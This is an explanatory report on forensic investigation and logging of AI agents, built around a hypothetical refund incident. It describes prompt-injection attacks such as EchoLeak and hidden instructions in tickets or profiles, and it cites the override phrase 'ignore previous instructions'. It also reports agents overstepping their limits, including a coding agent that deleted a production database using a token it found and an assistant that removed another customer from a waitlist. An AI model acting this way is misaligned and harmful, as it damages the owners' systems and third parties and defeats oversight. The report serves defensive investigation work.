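# Logging and forensic investigation of AI systems: what the records show and why model behaviour is hard to explain

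## How an AI application works and what an investigator needs from it

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after an incident to establish what the system did, why it did it, and which part of the system or which party was responsible. It belongs to digital forensics, the older practice of collecting, preserving and analysing digital evidence so that the findings withstand challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. Confusingly, many writers use the same term for investigators' use of AI to sort through seized phones and disks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, reserve it for cases where the AI system is itself the subject of the inquiry.

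Baggili and Behzadan named the field of AI forensics in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (2019). They expected AI to spread into critical systems faster than safety research could make it reliable, and they wanted investigations whose conclusions a court would accept. In the United States, that means satisfying the Daubert guidelines, which cover whether a method is testable, has a known error rate, has been peer reviewed and is accepted by the relevant scientists. In *Towards AI Forensics* (2020), Schneider and Breitinger reduced the investigation to whether the AI system caused the incident and why. Their example was a fictitious delivery drone that an attacker had retrained to drop its load on a person. They were fairly hopeful about looking inside such a system, since a neural network performs a few simple operations in a fixed order, whereas ordinary software can branch in thousands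 of ways.

That hope now seems less justified. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that an AI system leaves at each stage of its life and concludes that existing methods can handle almost everything around the model but very little of the model itself. It advises investigators to examine the model only as a last resort. (Breitinger is an author of both papers.) It also objects that the 2019 definition covers only "failures in AI enabled systems", which excludes crimes committed using an AI that worked as intended.

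### A refund, from ticket to payment

Suppose an online shop runs an AI customer-support agent. A customer writes that a $240 coffee machine never arrived. The courier's records show a signed delivery, and the shop's rules require a member of staff to approve any refund on a delivered order. The agent reads the ticket and issues the refund without that approval.

This agent is several pieces of software, and more than one company owns them. An outside provider trained the language model and runs it on its own servers. The shop's developers wrote the ordinary code around the model, often called scaffolding, which prepares the model's input and acts on its output. When the ticket comes in, the scaffolding assembles the context window, which is all the text the model receives for producing its next output. The scaffolding starts with the system prompt, which contains the developers' standing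 instructions and accompanies every request. Here it includes the rule about delivered orders. The scaffolding then searches a store of company documents for passages relevant to the ticket and adds what it finds, perhaps a page about lost parcels. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The scaffolding also adds the ticket and a description of each tool the model may use. The model receives all of this as one long text, and only its training inclines it to treat the system prompt as binding and the customer's message as mere information.

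The model cannot move money. It can only output a tool call, a structured request that other software do something on its behalf. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers that happens to include refunds for lost orders among its sample tools, describes the exchange in five steps:

1. The application sends the model a request, with a list of available tools.
2. The model returns a tool call.
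3. The application runs the corresponding code.
4. The application sends the result back to the model.
5. The model returns a final answer, or more tool calls.

Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* describes the same division, in which the model returns the function call and the developer's code runs it. In the shop's case, the model outputs the name of the refund tool, an order number and an amount. The shop's code sends these to the payment system under the shop's credentials, the payment system issues the refund, and the model writes the customer a friendly note.

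Small design choices in that chain can affect a later investigation. In its guide, OpenAI advises developers not to make the model supply facts that the application already has, such as an order number, which the code can attach to a refund by itself. If the shop followed that advice and the refund went to the wrong order, the mistake is in ordinary code, and any competent programmer can find it. The investigator has to look beyond that code if the model filled in the number.

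It may also have to go further back in time. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop like this one and takes actions as well as writing text. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) argues that an incident involving an agent stretches over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and reads from memory, whereas one input and one output may cover the whole event in a simpler AI system. The support agent might have looked up the order, searched the policies twice and opened the customer's earlier tickets before it called the refund tool, and something could have gone wrong at any of those steps.

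Most of these components can write logs, which are time-stamped records of events such as requests, errors and actions. Many organisations copy logs from across the business into a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which searches them together and raises alerts. The team that watches for attacks and responds to those alerts is called a security operations centre (SOC). The refund would probably not concern the SOC, because it was for an ordinary amount and the shop's own software requested it with a valid credential.

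### What happened, why, and who is responsible

The shop's managers will want to know what the agent did, why it did it, and whose fault it was. The answers come from different evidence, and some are harder to get than others.

Staeves and colleagues took a list of questions that investigators might ask, paired each with the kinds of evidence that could help answer it, and judged whether current techniques could obtain and analyse that evidence. They concluded that established techniques are enough to obtain and analyse evidence of the actions an AI system performed. The same is true of evidence about accountability, which consists of policies, design documents, audits and test results. Investigators can also obtain the records needed to link the system's actions to the input that caused them, but analysing those records requires techniques that do not exist yet. These ratings are the judgement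 of four researchers, who tried their scheme on a single real case, the US National Transportation Safety Board's inquiry into a 2018 crash in which an Uber automated test car struck a pedestrian. The case supports the ratings in one respect, since 26 of the 30 pieces of AI-related evidence they found in the public file concerned company procedure and documentation, such as the fatigue policy and the training of the safety drivers.

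A business is often responsible to the customer for what its chatbot says, even if nobody can explain why the chatbot said it. Fortune recounts that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts and regulators holding businesses to their chatbots' statements, regardless of the cause. A shop whose agent promises a refund may have to honour it.

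The cause matters a great deal between the other parties. If the customer planted a hidden instruction in the ticket, the shop has a fraud case. If the provider shipped a faulty model, the shop may have a claim against the provider. If the shop's own developers left out the approval check, the shop has neither. Staeves and colleagues point out that in criminal cases, nobody can attribute a system's malicious action to a person unless an investigator can show what caused the system to act.

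The standard of proof also depends on the purpose of the investigation. Pustozerova and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether incident reports should allow engineers to reproduce an incident or supply evidence for legal proceedings. An engineer who can reproduce the bad refund has enough to start on a repair, but a court will also want to know that the records are genuine and complete.

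### Six causes, one payment record

There are at least six plausible explanations for the refund.

| Possible cause | How it would produce the refund | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The ticket contained text, perhaps hidden, that the model treated as an instruction | The full context window |
| Corrupted document | Somebody altered the page on lost parcels | The document store as it stood that day, and its edit history |
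| Model update | The provider changed the model, and the new version gives way more readily | The exact model version and the provider's change log |
| Flaw from training | Poisoned or badly chosen training examples taught the model to approve such requests | Training data and weights |
| Excessive permissions | The refund tool accepted any order, with no check for staff approval | The tool's settings and credentials |
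| Chance | Output varies between runs on the same input, and this run went badly | Repeated runs under the same conditions |

In every row, the payment system would record the same order number, amount and credential. A log of tool calls would add little, because the call is also the same. An investigator with only these records can tell exactly what the agent did but not which row is true.

The rows can also overlap. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from aviation the idea that accidents arise from a chain of causes, and they sort those causes into three kinds. System factors, such as training data, the system prompt and the scaffolding, stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors are specific to a run and include the task, the tools and the information the agent came across. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent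 handled its input, such as overlooking the delivery record, though they add that the term does not imply a human-like mind. A successful injection would involve all three, because the ticket would contain the injected text (a contextual factor), the scaffolding would fail to filter it out (a system factor) and the model would act on it (a cognitive error).

Excessive permissions are a slightly odd item on the list because they explain how the refund could go through but not why the model requested it. The same gap appeared in April 2026, when a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's production database and its backups. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume.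 It then searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token's broad permissions explain the scale of the damage, but a company that only narrows its tokens' permissions still hasn't explained why the agent decided to delete anything.

The effects of a model update are hard to explain, even for the company that made it. Ezell and colleagues note that in April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI tentatively explained that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause this. A support agent built on such a model could well have started granting refunds more readily overnight, without anyone at the shop changing it.

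Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want investigators to treat as the null hypothesis that nobody attacked anything and a model working as designed produced the harmful output. Investigators with a security background may be slow to consider this. The rule seems sensible for the refund, where a vague sentence in the system prompt might be all there is to find.

Ezell and colleagues say that to choose among the candidate explanations, an investigator needs activity logs for each component, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about the tools. They give EchoLeak as an example of a case where outsiders lack this information. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to extract confidential data. The public advisories describe what the flaw allowed but omit the details that would pinpoint how and why the assistant complied.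 An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the assistant mistook the hidden text for a legitimate request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway, and cannot judge how well the repair works.

### What the investigator can reach

Few investigators get everything on that list. Dehghantanha and Homayoun think access shapes an investigation more than the type of AI system does, and they distinguish three levels of access.

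White-box access means having the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns input into output), the training data and the records of how the developer produced the model. Grey-box access, the most common kind in practice, covers the deployed application's logs, prompts, document store, tool-call records and settings, but not the weights or the training data. With black-box access, the investigator has only inputs, outputs and whatever else is visible from outside, and depends on the provider's cooperation for the rest. In the refund case, the model's provider has white-box access, the shop has grey-box access, and a consumer regulator starts with black-box access.

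The paper's running example resembles the refund case. A financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and, some weeks later, triggers an unauthorised transaction. The provider reports with high confidence that the steering came from poisoned examples in the data used for the model's final training. The firm finds that a suspicious entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its policy checks ran as configured, which supports a conclusion of medium confidence. The regulator builds a substitute model and can show a pattern of harmful behaviour, but cannot tell whether the fault is in the model or in its input. It then learns that the provider has already updated the original model.

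The case is invented, so the grades illustrate the scheme but do not test it. The grade of "High" looks generous, because having the weights lets an investigator look for an answer but does not guarantee one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that white-box techniques yield indicators of cause that are often approximate and hard to reproduce independently. Staeves and colleagues know of no forensic technique that can reliably tell from a model's behaviour whether somebody introduced a property on purpose or it emerged by accident.

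No single party to the refund has the whole system either. The provider has the weights, while the shop has its policy pages and payment records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun accept that real access is usually patchy and offer the levels as shorthand. The terms also vary between papers. Schneider and Breitinger (2020) used "white-box access" to mean having the source code, and "grey-box access" to mean having a compiled model whose memory use the investigator could observe.

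### What disappears first

Evidence also decays, and at very different speeds. Investigators of ordinary computers have long worked to an "order of volatility", which tells them to copy a machine's memory before its disks because the memory will be gone first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent for AI systems, running from the most fleeting evidence to the most durable:

1. The memory of the AI chips, which holds the activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input.
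2. The assembled context window.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit.
4. The working memory of the servers that run the application.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The document store.
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and any memory it keeps between runs.
8. The model's weights, including copies saved during training.
9. The training data and the history of how the developer produced the model.

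The first item usually can't be recovered after the fact. The next request may overwrite the chip's memory, so somebody must have set up the recording before the incident. The context window is usually lost when the request ends unless the application saves it. Existing logs are fairly easy to collect, but the usual problem is that there are none. The document store survives but keeps changing, so a copy that the shop makes in March is poor evidence of what the agent retrieved in February.

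Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the durable evidence at the bottom of the list, often the most useful for investigating poisoning or origin, usually sits with the provider, while the shop that suffered the loss is closest to evidence that may last only seconds. Durability also depends on how someone reaches the evidence. Weights are stable for the company that stores them, but a customer who reaches the model over the internet may find a different version the following week.

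Suppose the shop's accountants notice the refund three weeks later. The payment record is intact, and the record of the tool call may be too, but an editor has revised the page on lost parcels twice since the refund. The ticket still exists, but the context window that combined it with the retrieved passages is gone unless the application kept a copy. Without that copy, the shop will struggle to tell whether an injected instruction or a corrupted page caused the refund.

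## What AI applications log, and what is lost

Whether the shop kept that copy depends on choices its engineers made long before the refund, probably with no investigation in mind. Engineers keep logs mainly to find out why a request failed or was slow. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question, which leaves its developer guessing whether the model, a slow tool or a loop of retries was responsible. Logs also support billing, since providers commonly charge by the token (a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes), and access control, since someone must be able to check which credential opened which system.

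Web servers, databases and payment systems wrote such records long before anyone connected a language model to them. They write them automatically, so the shop will have plenty of logs even if nobody there has thought about investigating an AI system.

### What each layer records

The refund passed through six layers of software. Details vary from product to product, but the usual records look something like this:

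| Layer | Its job | What it usually records |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checks credentials and passes requests on | Time, caller, address requested, success or failure, duration |
| Application | Handles tickets and orders | Ticket and order numbers, errors, any messages the developers chose to write |
| Agent framework | Runs the loop of model calls and tool calls | Run identifier, order of steps, model name, token counts, why the model stopped |
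| Retrieval store | Finds relevant company documents | Time and duration of each search, sometimes the query and document identifiers |
| Tools | Look up orders and issue refunds | Tool name, success or failure, duration |
| Model provider | Runs the model | Account, model and token counts for billing, and sometimes prompts and outputs for a limited period |

The agent framework's log is the newest of these and often the most useful, because it can give every step in a run the same identifier. Without a shared identifier, investigators have to match entries from separate systems by timestamp, which is tedious for a single refund and unreliable when the shop handles several tickets a second. The payment system behind the refund tool keeps the most dependable record, since the shop needs it for its accounts, but that record begins only after the model has called the refund tool.

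### The refund as log entries

If every layer was working with default settings, the shop might find entries like these. The names and numbers are invented, and "in" and "out" are the model's input and output tokens.

```
14:02:07.113  gateway    POST /tickets  client=web  status=202  41ms
14:02:07.310  app        ticket=T-5821  order=A-1044  to=support-agent
14:02:07.402  retrieval  run=7f3c  search  documents=2  35ms
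14:02:07.655  framework  run=7f3c  step=1  model=large  in=3912  out=31
14:02:09.020  tool       run=7f3c  lookup_order  status=ok  88ms
14:02:09.214  framework  run=7f3c  step=2  model=large  in=4095  out=44
14:02:11.187  tool       run=7f3c  issue_refund  status=ok  412ms
14:02:11.342  payments   order=A-1044  refund=240.00  cred=support-agent
14:02:11.790  framework  run=7f3c  step=3  model=large  in=4164  out=96
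```

An investigator can tell from these nine lines that the agent looked up the order before refunding it and that the money left about four seconds after the ticket arrived. There is no sign that a member of staff approved anything. The provider's records do not appear because they are on the provider's servers.

The log entry shows that the order lookup succeeded but not what it returned, so it is consistent with two explanations. The model may have received the signed delivery record and ignored it. Or the lookup tool may have returned an order with the delivery field blank, in which case the model had no information showing that the rule applied, and the shop has an ordinary software bug.

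Five other things are missing:

| Missing | Nearest thing in the log | What the investigator cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The full context window | A count of 3,912 tokens | Whether the model received an injected instruction |
| The retrieved passage as it then stood | "documents=2" | Whether the page on lost parcels was already wrong that day |
| The system prompt version | Nothing | Whether the rule about delivered orders was in force, and in what words |
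| The exact model version | The general name "large" | Whether the provider had recently changed the model |
| The model's reasoning | Counts of output tokens | What grounds, if any, the model wrote down for the refund |

The token counts may still be useful. Suppose the investigator rebuilds the context window from the saved ticket and the current system prompt and policy pages, and the result is 3,600 tokens long. The logged count is 312 tokens higher, so some part of the original input was different. The investigator can't tell from the count which part, and even an exact match would not prove that the words were the same.

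### Prompt text is off by default

These sparse entries are close to what the main open standard, OpenTelemetry, recommends. This open-source project gives software a common format for recording its own operation. Its basic record is the span, which covers one operation from start to finish. Linked spans make up a trace of the whole request. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields that a span for a model call may contain and how strongly the project recommends each one.

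Only the type of operation and the provider's name are always required. The name of the requested model is required if available. The project recommends recording token counts, the reason the model stopped, the sampling temperature (a setting that controls how much the output varies) and the name of the model that actually responded. The responding model's name could fill one of the gaps in the refund log. In the project's own examples, an application requests "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613", a more specific name that would be much more useful to an investigator.

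The system prompt, the messages sent to the model, its replies, and the arguments and results of tool calls are all "opt-in" fields. The project tells makers of logging software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, citing sensitivity, size and storage cost. Visual Studio Code's Copilot, a coding assistant, has the same default, so users have to turn on a content-capture setting to include prompts and tool arguments in its telemetry.

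OpenTelemetry recommends two ways to record the text for developers who want it. They can put it directly in the spans, which the project considers best where volumes are manageable and privacy rules allow it, such as in testing before release. For live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, the project recommends storing the text separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. This would suit the shop well, since an engineer investigating a slow request could read the timings without reading customers' complaints.

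Records can still be incomplete after opting in. The convention for retrieval specifies at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document, neither of which contains the passage. A shop that switched on only this field would know that the page on lost parcels scored 0.95, but not what text the page contained at the time. Recording the messages sent to the model would also preserve the passage, although logging software may let users shorten or filter those messages.

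The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which covers the layer above the model call, is also marked "Development". The project says older logging software should keep producing the old format unless the user chooses the new one, so that existing systems don't break. An investigator who combines logs from two applications may therefore find the same fact under different names.

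### What the model provider keeps

If the shop saved no prompts, its provider may still have them for a while. How long depends on the company, the model and even the particular interface that the shop's developers used. These are the terms for some of the main interfaces, from OpenAI's documentation on customer data and from Anthropic's *API and data retention*:

| Service | Prompts and outputs by default | With zero data retention |
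|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | Abuse-monitoring logs may contain them for up to 30 days | OpenAI excludes them, with narrow exceptions |
| OpenAI, Responses | The same logs, plus a stored response for at least 30 days | OpenAI also ignores any request to store the response |
| OpenAI, Conversations | Kept until the customer deletes them | Not eligible |
| Anthropic, most models through the API | Not retained | Anthropic stores neither after returning the response |
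| Anthropic, Covered Models | At least 30 days | Unavailable without special authorisation |
| Anthropic, Managed Agents | Transcripts kept until the customer deletes them | Not eligible unless the customer hosts the agent |

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and responses after processing the request. Customers have to ask for it, and OpenAI has to approve them first. Even under this arrangement, Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag a session. The arrangement also does not cover features that need storage, such as Anthropic's code execution tool.

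The shop's accountants noticed the refund after three weeks. If the shop's agent used OpenAI's Responses interface with the standard settings, OpenAI would keep the stored response for at least nine more days. If it used one of Anthropic's ordinary models, Anthropic might have no copy, and the shop should not count on finding one. Anthropic's descriptions of this default differ slightly. Its *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that deletion is automatic within 30 days, which allows for some storage, whereas its developer documentation says that conversation content is not retained by default.

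How long records are kept can depend more on the product than on the company. Anthropic keeps transcripts of local sessions in Claude Code, its coding tool, for six years by default if they fall under its Compliance API, which gives organisations access to their records. The transcript of a programmer fixing the refund tool could therefore remain available for years longer than the context window of the refund.

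None of these stores records the model's internal computation. The closest is prompt caching, in which OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate numbers on the machine that processed a prompt, to avoid processing the same text again. OpenAI discards these numbers within 24 hours.

Buying a model through a cloud company adds another set of terms. Anthropic's retention policy covers the version of Claude on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages, but Google is the data processor for the version that Google manages, and Google's terms apply. On Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers, each model has a list of permitted retention modes, and AWS blocks requests from accounts set to any other mode. The only mode permitted for Claude Fable 5 is called "provider_data_share". From the wording alone, that name is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that data retained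 on Bedrock stays in the cloud provider's environment, so customers would benefit from finding out who holds the data before they have an incident.

Microsoft's logging also varies by product. In 2024, *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* listed abuse monitoring among the service's safeguards and stated that some features store message history. For AI applications made by other companies, Microsoft sells audit logs of user and administrator activity and retains them for 180 days. These logs may record that somebody used an application without including the full text the model received.

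The 30-day rule for Anthropic's most capable models is fairly new. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and explains that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this requirement with OpenAI's plan to keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models. Under the plan described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems would look for patterns across related requests, while the text stayed on the customer's infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff would receive only the category and severity of an alert.

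The companies' retention policies may be converging. Anthropic plans to let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, with a phased release from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it is offering some eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models. If customer-controlled storage becomes normal, the shop will have better evidence than it has now, but it may also have the only readable copy.

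### Reasoning that customers cannot read

Even a complete record of the exchange may lack the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Anthropic tells developers that the reasoning text they receive is never the raw chain of thought. It is at most a summary, and some models return no summary by default. Anthropic returns the full reasoning encrypted in a field called the signature, which the application sends back unchanged in later steps so that the model can continue from it.

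People who think they have logged everything may find that the model's reasoning is missing. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs on his own machine to inspect the reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text. He says full reasoning is available only under an enterprise agreement. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary.

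On several of the newest models, an encrypted reasoning block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account. Anthropic says this protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes its models harder to copy. If an unlinked account sends such a block, Anthropic's system drops the reasoning and processes the rest of the request without returning an error. A consultant who loaded the shop's saved run into her own account could be testing the model without its original reasoning, and she would see no warning in the response.

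### The Copilot file reads that left no normal entry

Most of these gaps come from settings or terms that a customer can look up. In 2025, however, a gap became known in the audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, a log that customers had every reason to think was complete. Copilot is an assistant that can open a company's stored files for an employee, and Microsoft automatically logs its interactions for organisations that have auditing enabled. If an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log should record the interaction and identify the file.

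On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without a matching entry in the audit log. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that he could reproduce this at will by asking Copilot to summarise a file without giving him a link to it. This worked on any file, including ones he had not previously opened through Copilot. He found the fault while testing a product that relied on the log, and concluded that employees could trigger it by accident.

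Accounts differ slightly on what remained in the log. Korman called the log empty, Heise's *AI assistant* reported that Copilot produced an empty entry, and Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reported that the gap was in the contents of the audit event. If the last account is right, an investigator could have seen that an employee used Copilot but not which file it read. The role of the link suggests that the log recorded the files Copilot cited in its answer but missed some that it only opened.

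Microsoft's response is known mainly from Pistachio's account. Microsoft told Korman that it would complete a fix on 17 August and rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical". It declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability, because it could fix Copilot without customers having to do anything. On 14 August it told him that it had no plans to tell customers about the flaw. Korman objected that companies use these logs in lawsuits and to meet legal duties, such as protecting health records under American law. He later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, had reported the same problem a year earlier.

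Korman has the stronger argument, at least for an investigator. Microsoft could fix the fault without its customers' help, but customers could not learn from a repair in August which entries were missing from June. For any date before the fix, the lack of an entry is only weak evidence that nobody read a file through Copilot.

### What research systems record

Researchers who build logging systems for agents tend to keep more than the refund log contains. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly retain inputs, outputs, timings and the context of each step. The standard advice for ordinary applications is to leave out inputs and outputs by default, so a method that diagnoses failures from research logs may need text that the shop never saved.

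Even these systems record an agent's reasoning and permissions less often than its tool calls. Wang and colleagues think this is because tool calls are easier to record, since software can observe them as they happen, while somebody has to arrange for the reasoning or the applicable permission to be logged. Permissions would be particularly useful in the refund case. An entry stating which approval rule, if any, the refund tool applied would settle the question of excessive permissions without any need to understand the model. When reasoning is missing, some tools use another model to reconstruct it from the inputs and outputs, but the result is an inference, not something the agent wrote.

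The surveyed systems also fail to track events that pass from one agent or component to another. Most record events from inside the agent's software, where they can link each action to a task. A smaller group records from outside, for example at a gateway between the agent and its tools, and few systems do both. At the shop, an external record would include a refund request that the agent framework failed to log, but it might not show which ticket led to the request.

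In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rated kinds of record by how well they answer a security auditor's questions. They judged that basic logs partly help to show where a risk entered and what damage followed, but do not directly support an explanation of why the agent acted. They judged that tracing partly helps with all three. They gave full marks on every question only to their own proposal, a graph that links an agent's inputs, goals, reasoning and actions, so they had an interest in the result. Their low mark for basic logs is still fair, because all six possible causes of the refund would leave the same payment record.

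Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing agents in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and found little reporting of logs built to reveal tampering. They also distinguish information that influenced an action from information that justified it, since a false memory can cause an agent to act without justifying the action. Even if a complete trace showed that the model received the shop's policy page just before the refund, the investigator would still have to work out whether the page led the model to pay or the model paid in spite of it.

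## The view that ordinary security monitoring would close the gap

A security team might leave that question to researchers. It would rather know why the refund tool paid out on a delivered order without staff approval, why nobody received an alert, and whether anyone outside the development team knew that the agent could issue refunds. On this view, most AI incidents come from loose permissions, missing inventories and poor monitoring, which security teams knew how to fix long before companies had language models. The view therefore holds that they should extend that work to AI applications before trying to explain the model.

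The refund case supports this view. An approval check in the refund tool's code would have blocked the payment whichever of the six explanations is correct, including chance. At PocketOS, a token with narrower permissions would have protected the production database whatever commands the coding agent issued.

### Old failures in new applications

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) makes this case using a year of security assessments, workshops and simulated attacks. Mandiant, a consulting business within Google, found that its clients' AI projects generally had no register of applications or their connections to the company's other systems. Developers often kept no list of the components they had used, and standard vulnerability scanners often missed AI-specific software. Some business units installed AI tools without telling the IT department, which is known as shadow AI. Old mistakes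 in file permissions also became more serious, because employees could now ask an assistant for misfiled documents they would never have found on their own.

Managers sometimes worried about the wrong risks. The leaders of one organisation told their security team to guard against theft of the model and poisoning of its training data, but their application called an outside provider's model, so the organisation had neither to protect. In another case, the real weakness was that developers had stored chatbot conversations in the browser's history.

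Mandiant's simulated attacks often exploited old flaws with new consequences. In several applications, the testers used SQL injection, a type of attack nearly 30 years old, to run database commands through the box where customers gave a chatbot their order number, and retrieved other records. In another test, they changed a user ID to plant an instruction in somebody else's profile, and the AI agent then emailed the testers that person's private data at every login.

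This is good evidence that the weaknesses are common among Mandiant's clients, but weaker evidence that they cause most AI incidents. Mandiant does not say how many clients had each problem, it sells the work it recommends, and its assessments can find faults that may never lead to harm.

The Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, takes a more moderate position in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its international partners. The paper treats AI security as part of cyber security, but advises organisations to strengthen both their established controls and their AI-specific practices, because a fault in one component of an agent can spread through its later steps.

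ASD (2026) describes an incident from August in which an AI assistant reserved gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo the removal. The booking system presumably had an ordinary security flaw, since it let one customer's software change another customer's place. But that flaw does not explain why the assistant exploited it when no attacker was directing the assistant.

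### Why SOCs rarely watch AI applications

A security operations centre (SOC) cannot collect logs from an application it does not know about. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), a survey for the security training organisation SANS, 63% of practitioners said it was hard to see where their organisation used AI models and what those models exposed, up from 56% a year earlier. Even when the SOC knows about an application, its analysts may not know what to look for. Mandiant reports that security teams "simply did not know where to start" and often lacked a basic understanding of the components.

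The logs usually belong to the developers, who chose what to record so they could diagnose slow or failed requests. Sharing a monitoring tool with the security team does not necessarily solve this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Embrace AI, Just Not at the Scale Marketing Suggests* describes a survey of 506 security leaders and practitioners by the software company Sumo Logic, in which 80% said their security and development-operations teams shared monitoring tools, but only 45% said the two teams were very aligned on tools and workflows. The shop's SOC could have access to the agent framework's log and still find no prompts in it, because nobody had asked the developers to save them.

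Saving the prompts costs money. The refund's three model calls had 12,171 input tokens in total, or roughly 49 kilobytes of text at four characters per token, while the nine log lines take up less than one kilobyte. Each call repeats most of the previous one, so removing the repetition could reduce the text to about 17 kilobytes, still far more than the log. SIEM vendors often charge by volume, and tianpan.co's *The SIEM Bill Your AI Feature Forgot to Include* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, puts typical list prices at $250 to $400 per gigabyte. According to Dynatrace's *State of Log Management in 2026*, based on a survey of 450 IT leaders, half of organisations exclude 86% of their logs on average to control costs. Dynatrace sells log management, so it has an interest in reporting this problem, but a company that already discards most of its logs is unlikely to want to store long prompts.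 Prompts also contain customers' private details, which a SIEM would expose to more people, and malicious text in a log can attack the software that displays it.

Injected instructions can also be hard to search for. Many detection rules match indicators of compromise, such as the fingerprint of a known malicious file or the address of a server that attackers have used. An injected instruction may have neither, because it can be an ordinary English sentence in a support ticket, which the shop accepts from anyone.

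In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why a list of forbidden phrases would not help much. An attacker can easily evade a filter for "ignore previous instructions" by phrasing the same request in one of countless other ways. SQL injection can be dependably prevented because a database can treat a customer's text purely as data, but a language model has no such boundary between data and instructions. He therefore advises using safeguards in ordinary code to limit what a manipulated model can do, and distrusting any product that promises to stop prompt injection.

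Commercial alerts tend to have the highest severity ratings for familiar signs of attack. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* rates access from a suspicious address and a known phishing link as High, but rates "Anomalous tool invocation", where an application uses a tool in an unexpected way, as Low. It also lists alerts for manipulative prompts, mostly rated Medium, and one for invisible characters that carry hidden instructions, rated High. A polite, visible request for a refund might not trigger any of these alerts.

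Analysts could look for unusual behaviour instead, but first they need to know what is usual. Microsoft's alert for unusual disclosures of sensitive data does not run on new resources for a certain period. Palo Alto Networks' *Unusual AI model invocation* lists a training period of 30 days for a similar alert. The shop could easily change its system prompt, tools or model within a month, and each change could alter what is usual.

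### One rule, and what it would catch

Mandiant tells security teams to ask developers for records of how much text goes into and out of the model, since a sudden change in the ratio may indicate an injection or an attempt to overload the system. This would be a poor way to detect an injection in the refund case, because an injected instruction of 312 tokens would make a 3,600-token input only about 9% longer, and a slightly wordy complaint would have the same effect.

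The other is the sequence of tool calls. Mandiant's example is an agent that reads a database and immediately makes an external call, which could mean that it is sending the data to an attacker. For the shop, a rule might look like this:

```
Raise an alert if, within one run, the agent:
  1. reads the customer database, and
  2. within 60 seconds, contacts an outside address
     that it has not used in the past 30 days
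```

The default log could not support even this simple rule. It gives the tool's name and the run identifier but not the address that the tool contacted, while a network log would give the address without the run identifier. Splunk, which sells a SIEM, recommends recording the steps at a gateway under a shared trace identifier so that analysts can connect them. With that in place, the rule would produce results like these:

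| What the agent does | Alert? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an injected instruction to send customers' addresses to an attacker's new server | Yes | Attack caught |
| Sends them to the attacker's account on a cloud service the shop already uses | No | Attack missed |
| Includes them in its reply to the attacker's ticket | No | Attack missed |
| Saves them to memory and sends them in a later run | No | Attack missed |
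| Looks up an order, then contacts a courier the shop hired yesterday | Yes | False alarm |
| Looks up an order, then issues the $240 refund | No | Improper refund missed |

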